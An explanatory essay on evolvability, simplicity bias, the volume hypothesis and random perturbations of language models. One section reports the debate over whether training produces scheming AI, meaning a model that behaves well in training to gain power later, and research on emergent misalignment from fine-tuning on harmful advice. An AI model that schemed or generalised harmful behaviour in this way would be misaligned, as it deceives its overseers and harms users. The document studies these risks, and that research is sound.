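The researchers used the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which has two relevant forms. One makes cellulose and forms a mat on the surface of the liquid, while the other makes no cellulose and lives in the mat. Each form creates conditions that favour the other. The researchers required every lineage to switch repeatedly between the two forms by mutation. Each lineage had six days to lose the mat-forming ability and three to regain it. A single colony of the required form then founded the next round. If a lineage failed to produce one, they declared it extinct and replaced it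 with a copy of a surviving lineage.

Selection within each vial therefore favoured cells that grew well at the time, while selection among lineages favoured those most likely to produce the next form by mutation.

The experiment had four groups of eight lineages. In two groups, the successful lineages had defective DNA repair genes, which raised the mutation rate of the whole genome at least 300-fold. A third group died out. In the fourth, a lineage evolved a high mutation rate in one small part of a single gene.

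The gene makes a protein that stops the cell from producing cellulose. The gene contains the seven-letter sequence GGTGCCC near its start, and the copying machinery sometimes slips and inserts a second copy of it. Cells read DNA in triplets, so seven extra letters shift the reading of everything that follows and ruin the protein. The cell then starts to make cellulose. The protein works again if a later slip removes the extra copy. Adding two more to the first extra copy also restores the protein, because three extra copies make 21 letters, or seven triplets. Each extra copy also makes slipping more likely.

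With one extra copy, the local rate of these slips was several hundred times that of the original bacterium, and with five it was more than 10,000 times as high. The mutation rate elsewhere didn't increase. Lineages in this group went extinct in 26% of transitions before they switched in this way and in 10% afterward.

The gene's history shows how selection could produce this ability to switch without foresight. Before the repeats appeared, a series of mutations had alternately damaged and restored the gene's function. Some of the repairs worked by making the cell read the gene more, up to 30 times as much as the original bacterium did, which makes copying slips more common. Each mutation spread because it helped the cells at the time, but it also affected how easily their descendants could switch. Lineages that switched easily then replaced those that didn't.

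In a follow-up experiment, Barnett and colleagues reduced the population 30-fold and allowed only 24 hours per switch. They started 32 lineages with one extra copy each. Most lineages made the first switch by losing that copy, and all of these died out at the next switch. Lineages that gained copies survived and averaged eight extra copies by the end.

Reliable switching also left more time for other improvements. When a change in the number of repeats stopped the cells from forming mats, an additional mutation came with the switch 21% of the time, compared with 6% for switches by other routes. At least some of the additional mutations were beneficial, and one pair together raised the fitness of the mat-forming type by about 40%.

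In the Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight*, Rainey said that the work shows how evolution can gain what appears to be "foresight". The foresight is only apparent, because the repeats slip whether or not a switch would help at that moment. But mutation now produces one particular outcome more often, and that outcome is useful because the same two conditions keep returning.

The researchers call their set-up contrived, since lineages in nature seldom face such strict and regular tests. They think disease-causing bacteria come closest. These bacteria often have similar repeats in genes that affect how they interact with their host, and they must survive repeated attacks by its immune system. The experiment is strong evidence that selection among lineages can produce evolvability, but it doesn't show how much of the evolvability found in nature arose this way.

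### Networks and programs

Researchers can also select artificial neural networks for how well they learn. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) briefly trained copies of a network by gradient descent and then scored them. The best networks became parents of the next generation, but passed on their parameters from before the training, with random noise added.

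The task was to match a set of plants and animals to their attributes. After 4,000 generations, a network needed only 148 passes of training to learn it, compared with 1,597 for a network that hadn't evolved. Yet without the training, the evolved networks did no better than at the start. Selection had improved their capacity to change usefully without improving what they could already do. (Pre-training might have a similar effect on the parameter settings near a language model's own.)

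The journal eLife judged the evidence incomplete and said it was unclear how much the models differed from earlier ones. Midler and Vazquez tested the networks on the task they had evolved to learn, so the speed-up may not extend to new tasks. The useful changes were steps of gradient descent, which are not random.

Programmers can instead leave the program as it is and improve the source of the mutations. Many of the random edits that Schulte's team tried did no harm, but harmless random edits seldom add anything. A language model trained on human code can generate more promising edits. These edits are not random in the sense used here, because the model's training makes some kinds of improvement more likely.

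In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Joel Lehman and colleagues compared conventional random edits to code with edits by a language model trained on programmers' past changes. They put one to five bugs into a short program that checks whether the number of 1s among four inputs is odd or even, then counted how often a single mutation repaired it. The success rate for random edits fell exponentially with the number of bugs and reached zero at five, while the language model's rate dropped only at the fifth bug.

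That task is a standard exercise, so the model's training data probably included many similar programs. But the team also used the model to evolve programs that design walking machines in a simulated world. This produced hundreds of thousands of working designs, although the original model's pre-training had not included that world.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, applies the same idea with stronger models. Language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the system builds on the better versions. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. Its developers tested the system with various parts removed, but didn't replace the language models with random edits, so the result doesn't show how much better the models' proposals worked than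 random edits would have.

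## Does the bias come from the space or from the training procedure?

A network with randomly chosen parameters tends to compute a simple function, but engineers find parameters by gradient descent rather than at random. They usually use a version called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates each step from a small random batch of the training examples. The simplicity of random networks helps explain the success of trained ones only if training preserves it.

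A trained network's success on unseen inputs needs explaining because modern networks often have more parameters than training examples, so they can fit the examples in many ways. The small network that Valle Pérez's team studied has seven binary inputs, which have 128 possible combinations. If it learns the right answers for 64 of them, there are still 2<sup>64</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup>, ways to answer the other 64. The network can compute nearly all of these functions, and most do no better than chance on the unseen inputs. Training still tends to find one that does well.

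One explanation, the volume hypothesis, is that among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that also work on new cases may fill far more of the space than those that don't. Training that reaches a low loss will then probably arrive at a good solution. The other explanation is that gradient descent has an implicit bias, meaning it tends to find good solutions even if they are rare among the settings that fit. Both explanations could be partly true.

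Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that how well a network generalises depends on the new cases as well as on the network and its training set. They therefore treat the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias. If a task's right answers were complex, the simple functions that occupy a large volume would be bad solutions.

### Changing the preference for simplicity

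Early studies of simplicity bias couldn't vary the bias much, so some other property of the networks might have been responsible for their success. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the bias by drawing the starting weights from bell curves of different widths. They used units whose output levels off, because large weights weaken the preference for simplicity in networks of such units. Networks drawn from narrow curves are ordered, while those from wide curves are chaotic, meaning that they magnify small differences in the input.

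The team used networks with ten layers of 40 units and the same seven binary inputs. For each target function, they trained networks from 1,000 random starts on 64 of the 128 input combinations until the networks made no errors on those, then tested them on the other 64. The most ordered networks they compared did much better than the most chaotic ones on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex targets. The ordered networks usually learned functions simpler than the target, while the chaotic ones usually learned more complex functions.

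Yet even the chaotic networks had a strong preference for simplicity. Before training, their simplest functions were about 10<sup>25</sup> times as likely as the average function. This wasn't enough, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2<sup>K</sup>. If the probability of each one falls as 2<sup>−αK</sup>, then

probability of getting some function of complexity K ∝ 2<sup>K</sup> × 2<sup>−αK</sup> = 2<sup>(1 − α)K</sup>.

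When α is 1, the two effects cancel and all levels of complexity are equally likely, which is roughly how the ordered networks behaved. When α is 0.9, functions with a complexity of 120 are, as a group, about 1,000 times as likely as those with a complexity of 20.

Mingard and colleagues then separated the effect of the network from the effect of the data, using Bayes' rule. The prior is the probability P(f) that random parameters compute the function f. The posterior is the probability of f once we keep only parameters that fit the training data. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs has about a (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup> chance of fitting m random examples, so averaged over training sets,

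posterior probability of f ∝ P(f) × (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>.

A function that is wrong on a tenth of a large set of inputs has about a 1 in 850 chance of fitting 64 random examples. This chance depends only on the data and the target, while the prior depends only on the network.

The team grouped functions by complexity and used this formula, with some approximations, to predict how complex the trained networks' functions would be. The formula doesn't include gradient descent, but its predictions matched the main trends in both ordered and chaotic trained networks. This match is stronger evidence than the chaotic networks' poor performance, because wider starting weights also change how gradient descent moves.

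The match is only between groups of functions, though. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* had compared individual functions by training between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starts and counting how often each function came up. These frequencies were close to the estimated posterior probabilities. But the estimates depended on an approximation for infinitely wide networks, which Pakman and colleagues say doesn't directly apply to the finite networks people use.

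Mingard's team also trained larger networks on two standard image datasets, using 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and 5,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10. Networks with wider starting weights again did worse. On the digits, the gap narrowed when the team made the target more complex by mislabeling a quarter or half of the training images. These networks were too large for the full calculation, so the team could only argue by analogy with the small ones.

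Mingard and colleagues claim only to explain why large networks generalise at all. But they expect gradient descent to matter when explaining why some generalise better than others. They think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser adds.

### Keeping only the random networks that fit

A direct way to test the volume hypothesis is to train networks without gradient descent. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) used a method called guess-and-check, which repeatedly draws all of a network's parameters at random until the network classifies every training example correctly.

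The networks had more than 10,000 parameters and had to tell apart two kinds of image, given 2 to 32 examples. The team showed that such a network could fit its training examples and still misclassify 10,000 test images. But the random networks that fitted the examples usually did much better, and the team reported that they did about as well as networks trained by SGD.

Chiang and colleagues made that comparison only between networks with similar losses, after adjusting for the overall size of the weights. They acknowledged that SGD would do much better without this restriction, because most of the networks that guess-and-check found had higher losses.

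Guess-and-check also quickly becomes impractical. A random function has a 1 in 2<sup>32</sup> chance, or about 1 in 4 billion, of correctly answering 32 questions with two possible answers each. For 600 questions with ten possible answers each, the chance is 1 in 10<sup>600</sup>. Random networks can do better than this when the data are simple, but not by enough to make guess-and-check practical. For training sets of 100 to 1,000 images in ten classes, Chiang and colleagues switched to methods that start with one network and repeatedly try small changes. These performed about as well as SGD, but the team accepted that this doesn't directly support the volume hypothesis, since a step-by-step search can have biases of its own.

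Theory gives some idea of what guess-and-check would do if we could wait long enough. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, are among those who have analysed it. Suppose that a random network computes exactly the right function with probability p. Guess-and-check then needs at most about 1/p tries on average. A function that is wrong on a share ε of cases passes m random examples with probability at most e<sup>−εm</sup>, so over 1/p tries we expect at most about e<sup>−εm</sup>/p false passes. This number becomes small once ε is well above ln(1/p)/m, and so

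error on new cases ≲ ln(1/p) / m.

If p is 2<sup>−100</sup> and there are 1,000 examples, the error should be no more than about 7%. As in Goldblum's bound, the number of parameters doesn't matter. The random search would take about 10<sup>30</sup> tries, so the result describes a typical random network that fits the examples but doesn't offer a practical way to find one. The result also requires p to be fairly large, and some simple functions have a very small p.

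### The chance of drawing a trained network

For larger networks, researchers can start from a trained one and estimate how much of the space around it gives nearly the same behaviour. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, did this for Pythia 31M, a small language model. They estimated that the chance of drawing parameters at random and landing in the region around the trained model, where the predicted probabilities are nearly the same, is about

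1 in 10<sup>360,000,000</sup>.

That is about 12 zeros for each parameter. The volume hypothesis is about how the volume of good solutions compares with that of bad ones, and both can be tiny, so the number doesn't count against it.

The method picks a random direction from the trained parameters and measures how far they can move that way before the model's predictions change by more than a set amount. It repeats this for many directions and calculates a volume from the distances. But a few directions can account for nearly all the volume, and random sampling can miss them. The same would happen with a very thin, wide pancake in millions of dimensions, because almost every random direction from its centre would soon leave the pancake. Scherlis and Belrose reduced the error by using information from training to favour flatter directions, but they don't know how close their estimates are to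 the true volume.

They also compared two image classifiers, one of which they had "poisoned" by training it to do well on the training images and badly on a separate set. By the end of training, the region around the poisoned network was smaller. The volume hypothesis predicts this, but the result isn't enough to establish the hypothesis, because bad regions could each be smaller and still fill most of the volume if there are enough of them.

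Scherlis and Belrose think the strong version of the hypothesis, in which training draws each solution with exactly its posterior probability, is probably false. Gradient descent moves much faster along steep directions than along gentle ones, so within a single region its results don't spread out as random samples would. Scherlis and Belrose find a weaker version more plausible, in which the chance of ending up in a region depends on the region's volume.

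### What gradient descent adds

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the guess-and-check experiments and found a flaw in the original comparison. Chiang's team had started SGD from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, a much wider range than usual. Such networks produce large outputs, so once they classify the training examples correctly, their loss is close to zero and gradient descent almost stops.

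With that starting point and 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess-and-check averaged 82.8%. With a standard starting point, SGD reached 96.3%, but guess-and-check didn't improve, because the overall size of a layer's weights doesn't affect how these networks classify images.

Peleg and Hein also ran SGD starting from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already classified every training image correctly, but SGD still improved nearly all of them on new images. So on this task, networks in most of the volume that fits the training data do worse on new images than networks trained with SGD.

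One likely reason is that SGD favours large margins. A network's margin on an image is roughly how far the image could change before the network changed its answer. For two classes, a standard loss on each example is

loss = ln(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>),

where z is the network's score for the right class minus its score for the wrong one. The answer is right whenever z is above zero, but the loss keeps falling as z rises, so training continues after every answer is right. It also concentrates on the narrowest successes. An example with z = 2 pulls on its score about 2,600 times as hard as one with z = 10. For linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent moves towards the boundary with the largest possible margin. Guess-and-check accepts any network that gets every answer right, however narrowly.

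This leaves it unclear whether the preference comes from gradient descent or from the loss. Guess-and-check might do better if it also required a large margin, which is presumably why Chiang's team compared networks with similar losses. Peleg and Hein checked this by stopping SGD after one pass through the training data, when its losses were similar to those of guess-and-check. SGD was still more accurate at the same loss, so part of its advantage seems to come from the procedure itself.

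They found that as networks got wider, SGD gave larger margins and better results on new images, while guess-and-check hardly changed. As networks got deeper, guess-and-check did worse, and SGD either did worse or stayed the same. They attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the network's design, at least for such small training sets.

Gradient descent may also favour flat regions, where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss. Part of the reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose the loss along one direction is ½hx², where x is the distance from the bottom and h is the curvature. A step of gradient descent with step size η changes x to

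(1 − ηh)x.

If the curvature h is greater than 2/η, where η is the step size, each step overshoots the bottom and ends further away than it started. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent can't settle anywhere with a curvature above 20. The University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer "Flatter" Solutions* reports on research in which instabilities during training push networks towards flatter solutions.

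We can't use flatness to decide between the two explanations, because flat regions are also large, so random sampling would favour them too. Flatness also doesn't guarantee good results, since flat and sharp parameter settings can compute the same function. Theorists have constructed a case in which one of the flattest possible solutions is wrong on every input outside the training data.

### Does more data close the gap?

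Other researchers have found evidence for the volume hypothesis with much larger training sets. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used physicists' methods for simulating molecules to estimate how much volume corresponds to each combination of training loss and test performance. At low training loss, the most common kind of network generally did at least as well as networks trained by SGD.

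Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of training data explained the disagreement. They studied networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either 1 or −1, and trained them on 30, 300 or 600 images from MNIST or from Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of pictures of clothing. Guess-and-check couldn't handle this, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm. It takes a random walk through the settings, flipping a few weights at a time, and keeps a running estimate of how many settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. If g is that estimate, it accepts a proposed move with probability

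min(1, g(current) / g(proposed)).

The walk therefore tends to leave common combinations for rare ones. Each visit also raises the estimate for the current combination, making another visit less likely. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates show their relative volumes. The longest run took 645 hours.

The table gives test accuracy for the smallest of the three network designs. The figure for random settings is the most common accuracy among those that fit all the training images.

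| Dataset | Training images | Random | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

The gap was smaller with 600 images than with 30 for every design and on both datasets, whether Pakman and colleagues trained on all the images at each step or on small batches. They conclude that gradient descent's own bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the network's design matters more as the amount of data grows.

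This reconciliation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests. The gap narrowed mostly between 30 and 300 images, and in 4 of the 12 comparisons it widened again between 300 and 600. Some narrowing is also inevitable as both methods approach 100% accuracy. On MNIST, the random networks in the table made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so gradient descent's lead grew in relative terms. On Fashion-MNIST, however, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4, and it also fell on MNIST when the team trained the same design in small batches.

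Results on width also conflict. Pakman and colleagues found that wider random networks did better, whereas Peleg and Hein found little change. The published version of Yang's study (2026) reports that high-volume solutions have a greater advantage over SGD in narrower networks. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) proved that in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network, guess-and-check gets worse with width and better with depth. Peleg and Hein found the opposite for depth. The answer evidently depends on the network and the task, and nobody has made such measurements on a network close to the size of a modern language model.

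Gradient descent can also do worse than typical random solutions. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but does well on new cases only after much more training. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* that gradient descent lowers the loss too fast and traps the network in a poor solution, much as a liquid that cools too quickly becomes glass instead of forming crystals. They found that the advantage of high-volume solutions was especially large in grokking.

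### Functions that gradient descent can't find

Gradient descent may be unable to find some functions that occupy a meaningful share of the volume of parameter space. For example, a task's right answers might come from a cipher with a secret key, so that they look random to anyone without the key. A large enough network can have the cipher and the key built into its weights. Suppose random parameters would produce this network with probability 2<sup>−10,000</sup>.

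Networks that compute other functions can match the answers only by luck, and their combined chance of matching m yes-or-no answers is about 2<sup>−m</sup>. With 20,000 training examples, the right function is therefore about 2<sup>10,000</sup> times as likely as all the wrong functions that happen to match, taken together. Given enough time, guess-and-check would almost certainly return the right function.

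Gradient descent would almost certainly fail. In a good cipher, changing one digit of the key produces an unrelated output, so a nearly right key gives no better answers than a completely wrong one. The loss then contains no information about which way to move. A big enough network would memorise the 20,000 answers instead, and do no better than chance on new cases.

Maynard Smith expected some useful proteins to be unreachable for much the same reason, because none of their neighbours work. Few practical tasks resemble codebreaking, so the argument doesn't conflict with the results on images. But it rules out the claim that gradient descent always finds solutions in proportion to their volume, because the chance of finding a solution also depends on the route to it.

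### Predicting an AI's goals by counting

A dispute about the goals of future AI systems depends on the same distinctions. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith (2023) examined whether a model might behave well during training in order to gain power later, which he called scheming. One of his arguments is based on counting possible goals. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal, close to what the training rewards, to score well, whereas almost any long-term goal could give a schemer a reason to perform well for now. More of the possible high-scoring models therefore seem to be schemers, so perhaps training is likely to produce one.

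Carlsmith put more trust in a looser version of this argument. He said that if there are many ways for a model to be a schemer and still score well, scheming deserves serious weight unless there is some reason to think that training will avoid it. He put the chance of scheming at about 25%, under certain assumptions about how developers train advanced models, but he based that estimate on other arguments as well.

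Nora Belrose, who co-wrote the study of Pythia's volume, and Quintin Pope rejected this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They pointed out that a parallel argument would prove that neural networks can't generalise. Vastly more of the functions that fit the training data do badly on new cases than do well, so by counting we should expect training to produce a bad one, but it usually doesn't. They blamed the assumption that all the possibilities are equally likely, which Häggström also criticised in Dembski's argument about evolution.

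Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that Belrose and Pope had only refuted an argument that counts functions, and that a sound counting argument has to count parameter settings or programs. Many functions fit the training data and fail elsewhere, but most are complex and each comes from very few settings, so counting settings would correctly predict that networks generalise. By the same logic, we can't tell how likely scheming is by counting goals, because some goals may take up far more of the parameter space than others.

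The reply is right about what to count, but it doesn't show that more parameter settings produce schemers than produce models with the goal the developers want. Suppose there are a million possible scheming goals and one desired goal. If each scheming goal takes 10 more bits to specify in the parameters, it has about a thousandth of the desired goal's volume, and all the scheming goals together have about 1,000 times as much. If each takes 30 more bits, together they have only about a thousandth as much. Nobody has measured these quantities, and even a correct count of settings wouldn't be enough to predict the result of training if gradient descent reaches some settings more easily than others.

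Researchers have made a related measurement for a simpler kind of bad behaviour. A language model fine-tuned on harmful answers in one subject sometimes starts to behave badly in others, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025, with a follow-up paper in 2026), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues asked why a model fine-tuned only on bad medical advice doesn't just learn to give bad medical advice.

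They found that a model could learn the narrow behaviour only if they added a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. The general solution, in which the model behaved badly across many subjects, fitted the bad medical advice better than the narrow one for the same size of parameter change. When they added noise to both sets of changes, the loss rose more slowly for the general solution. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solution moved back towards the general one.

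The noise test suggests that the general solution occupies a larger region of the parameter space, and the continued training shows that gradient descent moves towards it, so here the space and the training procedure both favour the general solution. Although all the training examples were medical, the models had already learned from a huge amount of human writing, and probably had some general representation of harmful behaviour that a small change could strengthen. The result therefore applies to solutions near a pre-trained model, and the bias could be different in a network that starts from random parameters.

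## Why can random changes improve a large language model?

Some parameter settings close to those of a pre-trained language model do better than the original on particular tasks. In large models, adding random noise to the parameters seems to find these settings surprisingly often. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) call the neighbourhood of a large model a thicket, in contrast to the haystack around a small model, where good solutions are rare.

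### How often noise helps

Gan and Isola measured solution density, which is the chance that random noise raises a model's score on a task by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m].

θ stands for the model's parameters, ε for the noise and s for the score. If 100 of 1,000 noisy copies score at least 5 percentage points higher than the original, the density for that margin is about 10%.

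The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, at a noise scale of 0.005. The density rose with model size for several margins. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the share of noisy copies that did at least as well as the original rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%.

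These shares include copies that only tied with the original, so the shares that improved are smaller. Noise of this size can also lower scores on other tasks, as it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's coding score in Chen and colleagues' tests.

It may seem odd that training leaves better settings so close by. Gan and Isola point out that pre-training minimises an average over many tasks. At the lowest point of the average loss, the slopes for the separate tasks cancel out, but each task can still have a slope of its own. The earlier formula for noise and curvature then gives a rough estimate of how often noise should help. If a task's loss has slope g and total curvature Tr(H), noise of scale σ lowers the loss with probability

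P(lower loss) ≈ Φ(−σ Tr(H) / 2|g|),

where |g| is the steepness of the slope and Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. When σ Tr(H) / 2|g| is 3, only about 0.1% of noisy copies improve. When it is 1, 16% do, and when it is 0.1, 46% do. Density would therefore rise with size if larger models had less curvature for a given slope. That is only a possibility, and Gan and Isola accept that their results don't fully explain why thickets form.

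### An experiment on simple signals

To find out why random changes can improve a large language model, researchers studied a much smaller network that predicts the next value of a curve from the values before it. They pre-trained one version on a mixture of straight lines, sine waves, square waves and other shapes, pre-trained another on straight lines only, and left a third without pre-training. They then made 1,000 randomly changed copies of each version and looked for copies that correctly continued a particular straight line.

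Without pre-training, the noise hardly changed the predictions, and stronger noise changed them without making any of them good. After pre-training on the mixture, the noisy copies continued the line in many different ways that resembled the shapes the network had learned, and the best copies followed the line well. After pre-training on lines alone, the original network was already almost perfect, so noise had nothing to improve.

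In a further test, Gan and Isola chose copies of the mixture-trained network by their performance on one type of curve, and the chosen copies also did better on new curves of that type. The original network couldn't reliably identify a curve's type from a short beginning. Noise could therefore improve its predictions of straight lines, for example, just by biasing it towards a shape it had already learned.

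### Are the improved copies specialists?

Noisy copies of a language model might be better all round, or they might gain on one task and lose on others. To find out, Gan and Isola ranked 500 copies on each of seven tasks, which included maths, coding, chemistry and putting the sentences of a story in order. They then calculated

D = 1 − average correlation between the rankings on two different tasks.

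D is 0 if the same copies rank highest on every task, and 1 if a copy's rank on one task is unrelated to its rank on another. D was higher for larger models, and many copies ranked high on some tasks and low on others. Gan and Isola conclude from this that the copies are specialists.

The measure can't fully support that conclusion, because luck also produces unrelated rankings. Every copy gets some borderline questions right or wrong by chance, and its luck on maths is independent of its luck on chemistry. In small models, the rankings may agree mainly because the noise makes some copies worse at everything. If the noise does less of this general damage to larger models, D will rise even if no copy has a real speciality.

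### Voting among the best copies

Gan and Isola used noisy copies in a method called RandOpt. They made as many as 5,000 copies of a model, with noise scales of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, and gave each copy the same 200 training questions. They kept the 50 copies with the highest scores. For every new question, all 50 give an answer and RandOpt uses the most common one.

The search requires generating a million answers, but it uses no gradients, and all the copies of the model can run at once. With 2,000 copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, the search took 3.2 minutes on a cluster of 200 processors.

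They compared RandOpt with PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods in which a model tries out answers and gradient steps make high-scoring answers more likely. They also tried evolution strategies (ES), which scores noisy copies of the model, as RandOpt does, but then moves the model along a score-weighted average of the noise and repeats. All these methods had the same computing budget for training. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. MATH-500 is a set of competition math problems, and the chemistry task is to sort reactions into ten types.

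| Method | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.0 | 79.8 | 58.6 | 38.5 |
| PPO | 35.3 | 83.1 | 64.1 | 44.7 |
| GRPO | 32.6 | 83.2 | 64.6 | 49.7 |
| ES | 55.6 | 85.8 | 61.9 | 52.9 |
| ES with 50 votes | 61.9 | 87.9 | 67.7 | 39.8 |
| RandOpt | 58.4 | 87.1 | 68.7 | 42.3 |

RandOpt did well on maths, but the comparison with PPO and GRPO is uneven because they gave one answer per question and RandOpt gave 50. When ES also had 50 votes, it scored slightly higher than RandOpt on Countdown and GSM8K. RandOpt also depends on a good starting model. It failed on a version of GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters, and its scores stayed near zero on networks without pre-training.

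Part of the gain is superficial, because a strict marking program rejects a correct number in the wrong format, and some noisy copies just get the format right. In one run on GSM8K, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 86.7% with RandOpt, and about three-fifths of the newly correct answers were formatting fixes. Questions where the original model had the right number in the wrong format contributed 19.0 points, and questions it had got wrong contributed 12.3 points.

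Voting can correct wrong answers even if no copy reasons better than the original, though Gan and Isola count the 12.3 points as better reasoning. Suppose each copy has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly, and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time. One copy is usually wrong, but out of 50 votes, the right answer gets about 20 and each wrong answer gets about 5 at most, so the most common answer is nearly always right.

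### The same gains from a frozen model

If most of the improvement comes from voting, any source of varied answers might work as well as noise in the parameters. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* by adding noise to the model's output instead of its parameters.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and in the simplest procedure the highest score wins. Dufour and colleagues drew a random number ε<sub>v</sub> for each token v and added it, multiplied by a noise scale σ, to that token's score. They kept the same numbers at every step and for every question. If p(v) is the token's original probability, its new probability is

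p′(v) ∝ p(v) × e<sup>σε<sub>v</sub></sup>.

For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a model with public training data, they used a noise scale of 2. At this scale, a token that draws a 1 becomes about seven times as likely relative to a token that draws a 0. Each set of random numbers gives a version of the model with lasting preferences for certain words. As in RandOpt, they selected the best 50 versions and took a vote among their answers.

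This raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.3% to 81.3%. Noise in the parameters gave 74.7% with 1,000 copies and 80.7% with 5,000. The team also compared the two methods more closely, using Gan and Isola's own code and 5,000 copies for each. The difference was within statistical error for 22 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Of the other six, the output biases did significantly better on three and significantly worse on three.

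On strong models, even the selection step is hardly necessary. The team sampled 50 answers from the original model, picking each token at random according to its probability, and took a vote. This scored 77.7% on MATH-500 and 92.1% on Countdown, where RandOpt scored 91.7% and a single answer from the original model scored 66.6%. Gan and Isola had reported only 66.8% for sampling and voting with the same model on Countdown, which made RandOpt look far better than voting alone. The two teams may have sampled differently, since voting helps little when nearly all the answers are the same.

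Selection matters more for weak models, whose most common answer is often wrong. On Countdown, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 24.9% with sampling and voting, 33.2% with noise in its parameters, and 40.4% with output biases. Selection works only if a version behaves consistently from one question to the next. Ordinary sampling uses fresh randomness every time, so a good score on the training questions wouldn't predict later performance.

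Some of the gains mean very little. On the chemistry task, both kinds of noise raised that model's score from 6.3% to 31.9%, which is exactly what it would get by always naming the most common type of reaction.

Output biases can replace noise in the parameters because a small change to the parameters shifts the output scores almost linearly. At a noise scale of 0.001, a linear approximation correctly predicted 89.7% of the changes in OLMo's preferred token. The location of the noise in the network also mattered little. On Countdown, noise in a single component of the first layer produced at least 85% of RandOpt's gain.

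### Are any single copies better?

Dufour and colleagues have undercut Gan and Isola's explanation of why RandOpt works by showing that ordinary variation, selection and voting produce about the same gains without expert copies near the original. But Gan and Isola measured solution density in single copies, without voting, so this result doesn't refute that measurement. They also used stronger noise, at a scale where the linear approximation predicts fewer than half of the changes. They tested models of up to 32 billion parameters, while Dufour and colleagues' language experiments stop at 7 billion. Dufour and colleagues acknowledge that there may be useful structure near the original parameters.

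A high score on the training questions is poor evidence that a copy is better, because the highest score among many copies is partly due to luck. Suppose 1,000 copies each have a 60% chance of getting any question right, independently of one another. On 200 questions, the best copy would typically score about 71%. Real copies give many of the same answers, so luck raises the best score by less than this, but the effect is still large. On Countdown, the best noisy copy of OLMo beat the original by 11 points on the questions used to select it, but by only 2.4 points on new ones.

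*Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues, 2026) also reports modest gains from keeping only the best of 1,000 copies. On new questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 improved from 61.5% to 66.1% on GSM8K but fell from 41.0% to 39.8% on MATH-500. A vote among the top 20 copies reached 72.4% on GSM8K and 53.6% on MATH-500.

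Some neighbours are much better, though. Cendra and colleagues also searched with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier scores to choose which noise to try next. One search found a copy of the 3-billion-parameter model that scored 34.5% on new Countdown problems, compared with 15.5% for the original. Later searches never found that region again, even when they covered the same part of the space. These preliminary results suggest that modest improvements can be fairly common but large ones are rare.

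In one of two other tests for structure, Dufour and colleagues averaged the parameters of the 50 selected copies of OLMo into one model. It scored 68.4% on Countdown, up from 66.6%, and 62.0% on MATH-500, down from 63.3%. If the copies shared a real improvement, averaging should largely keep it while cancelling out the unrelated noise. These scores are therefore fairly good evidence that the copies shared little improvement.

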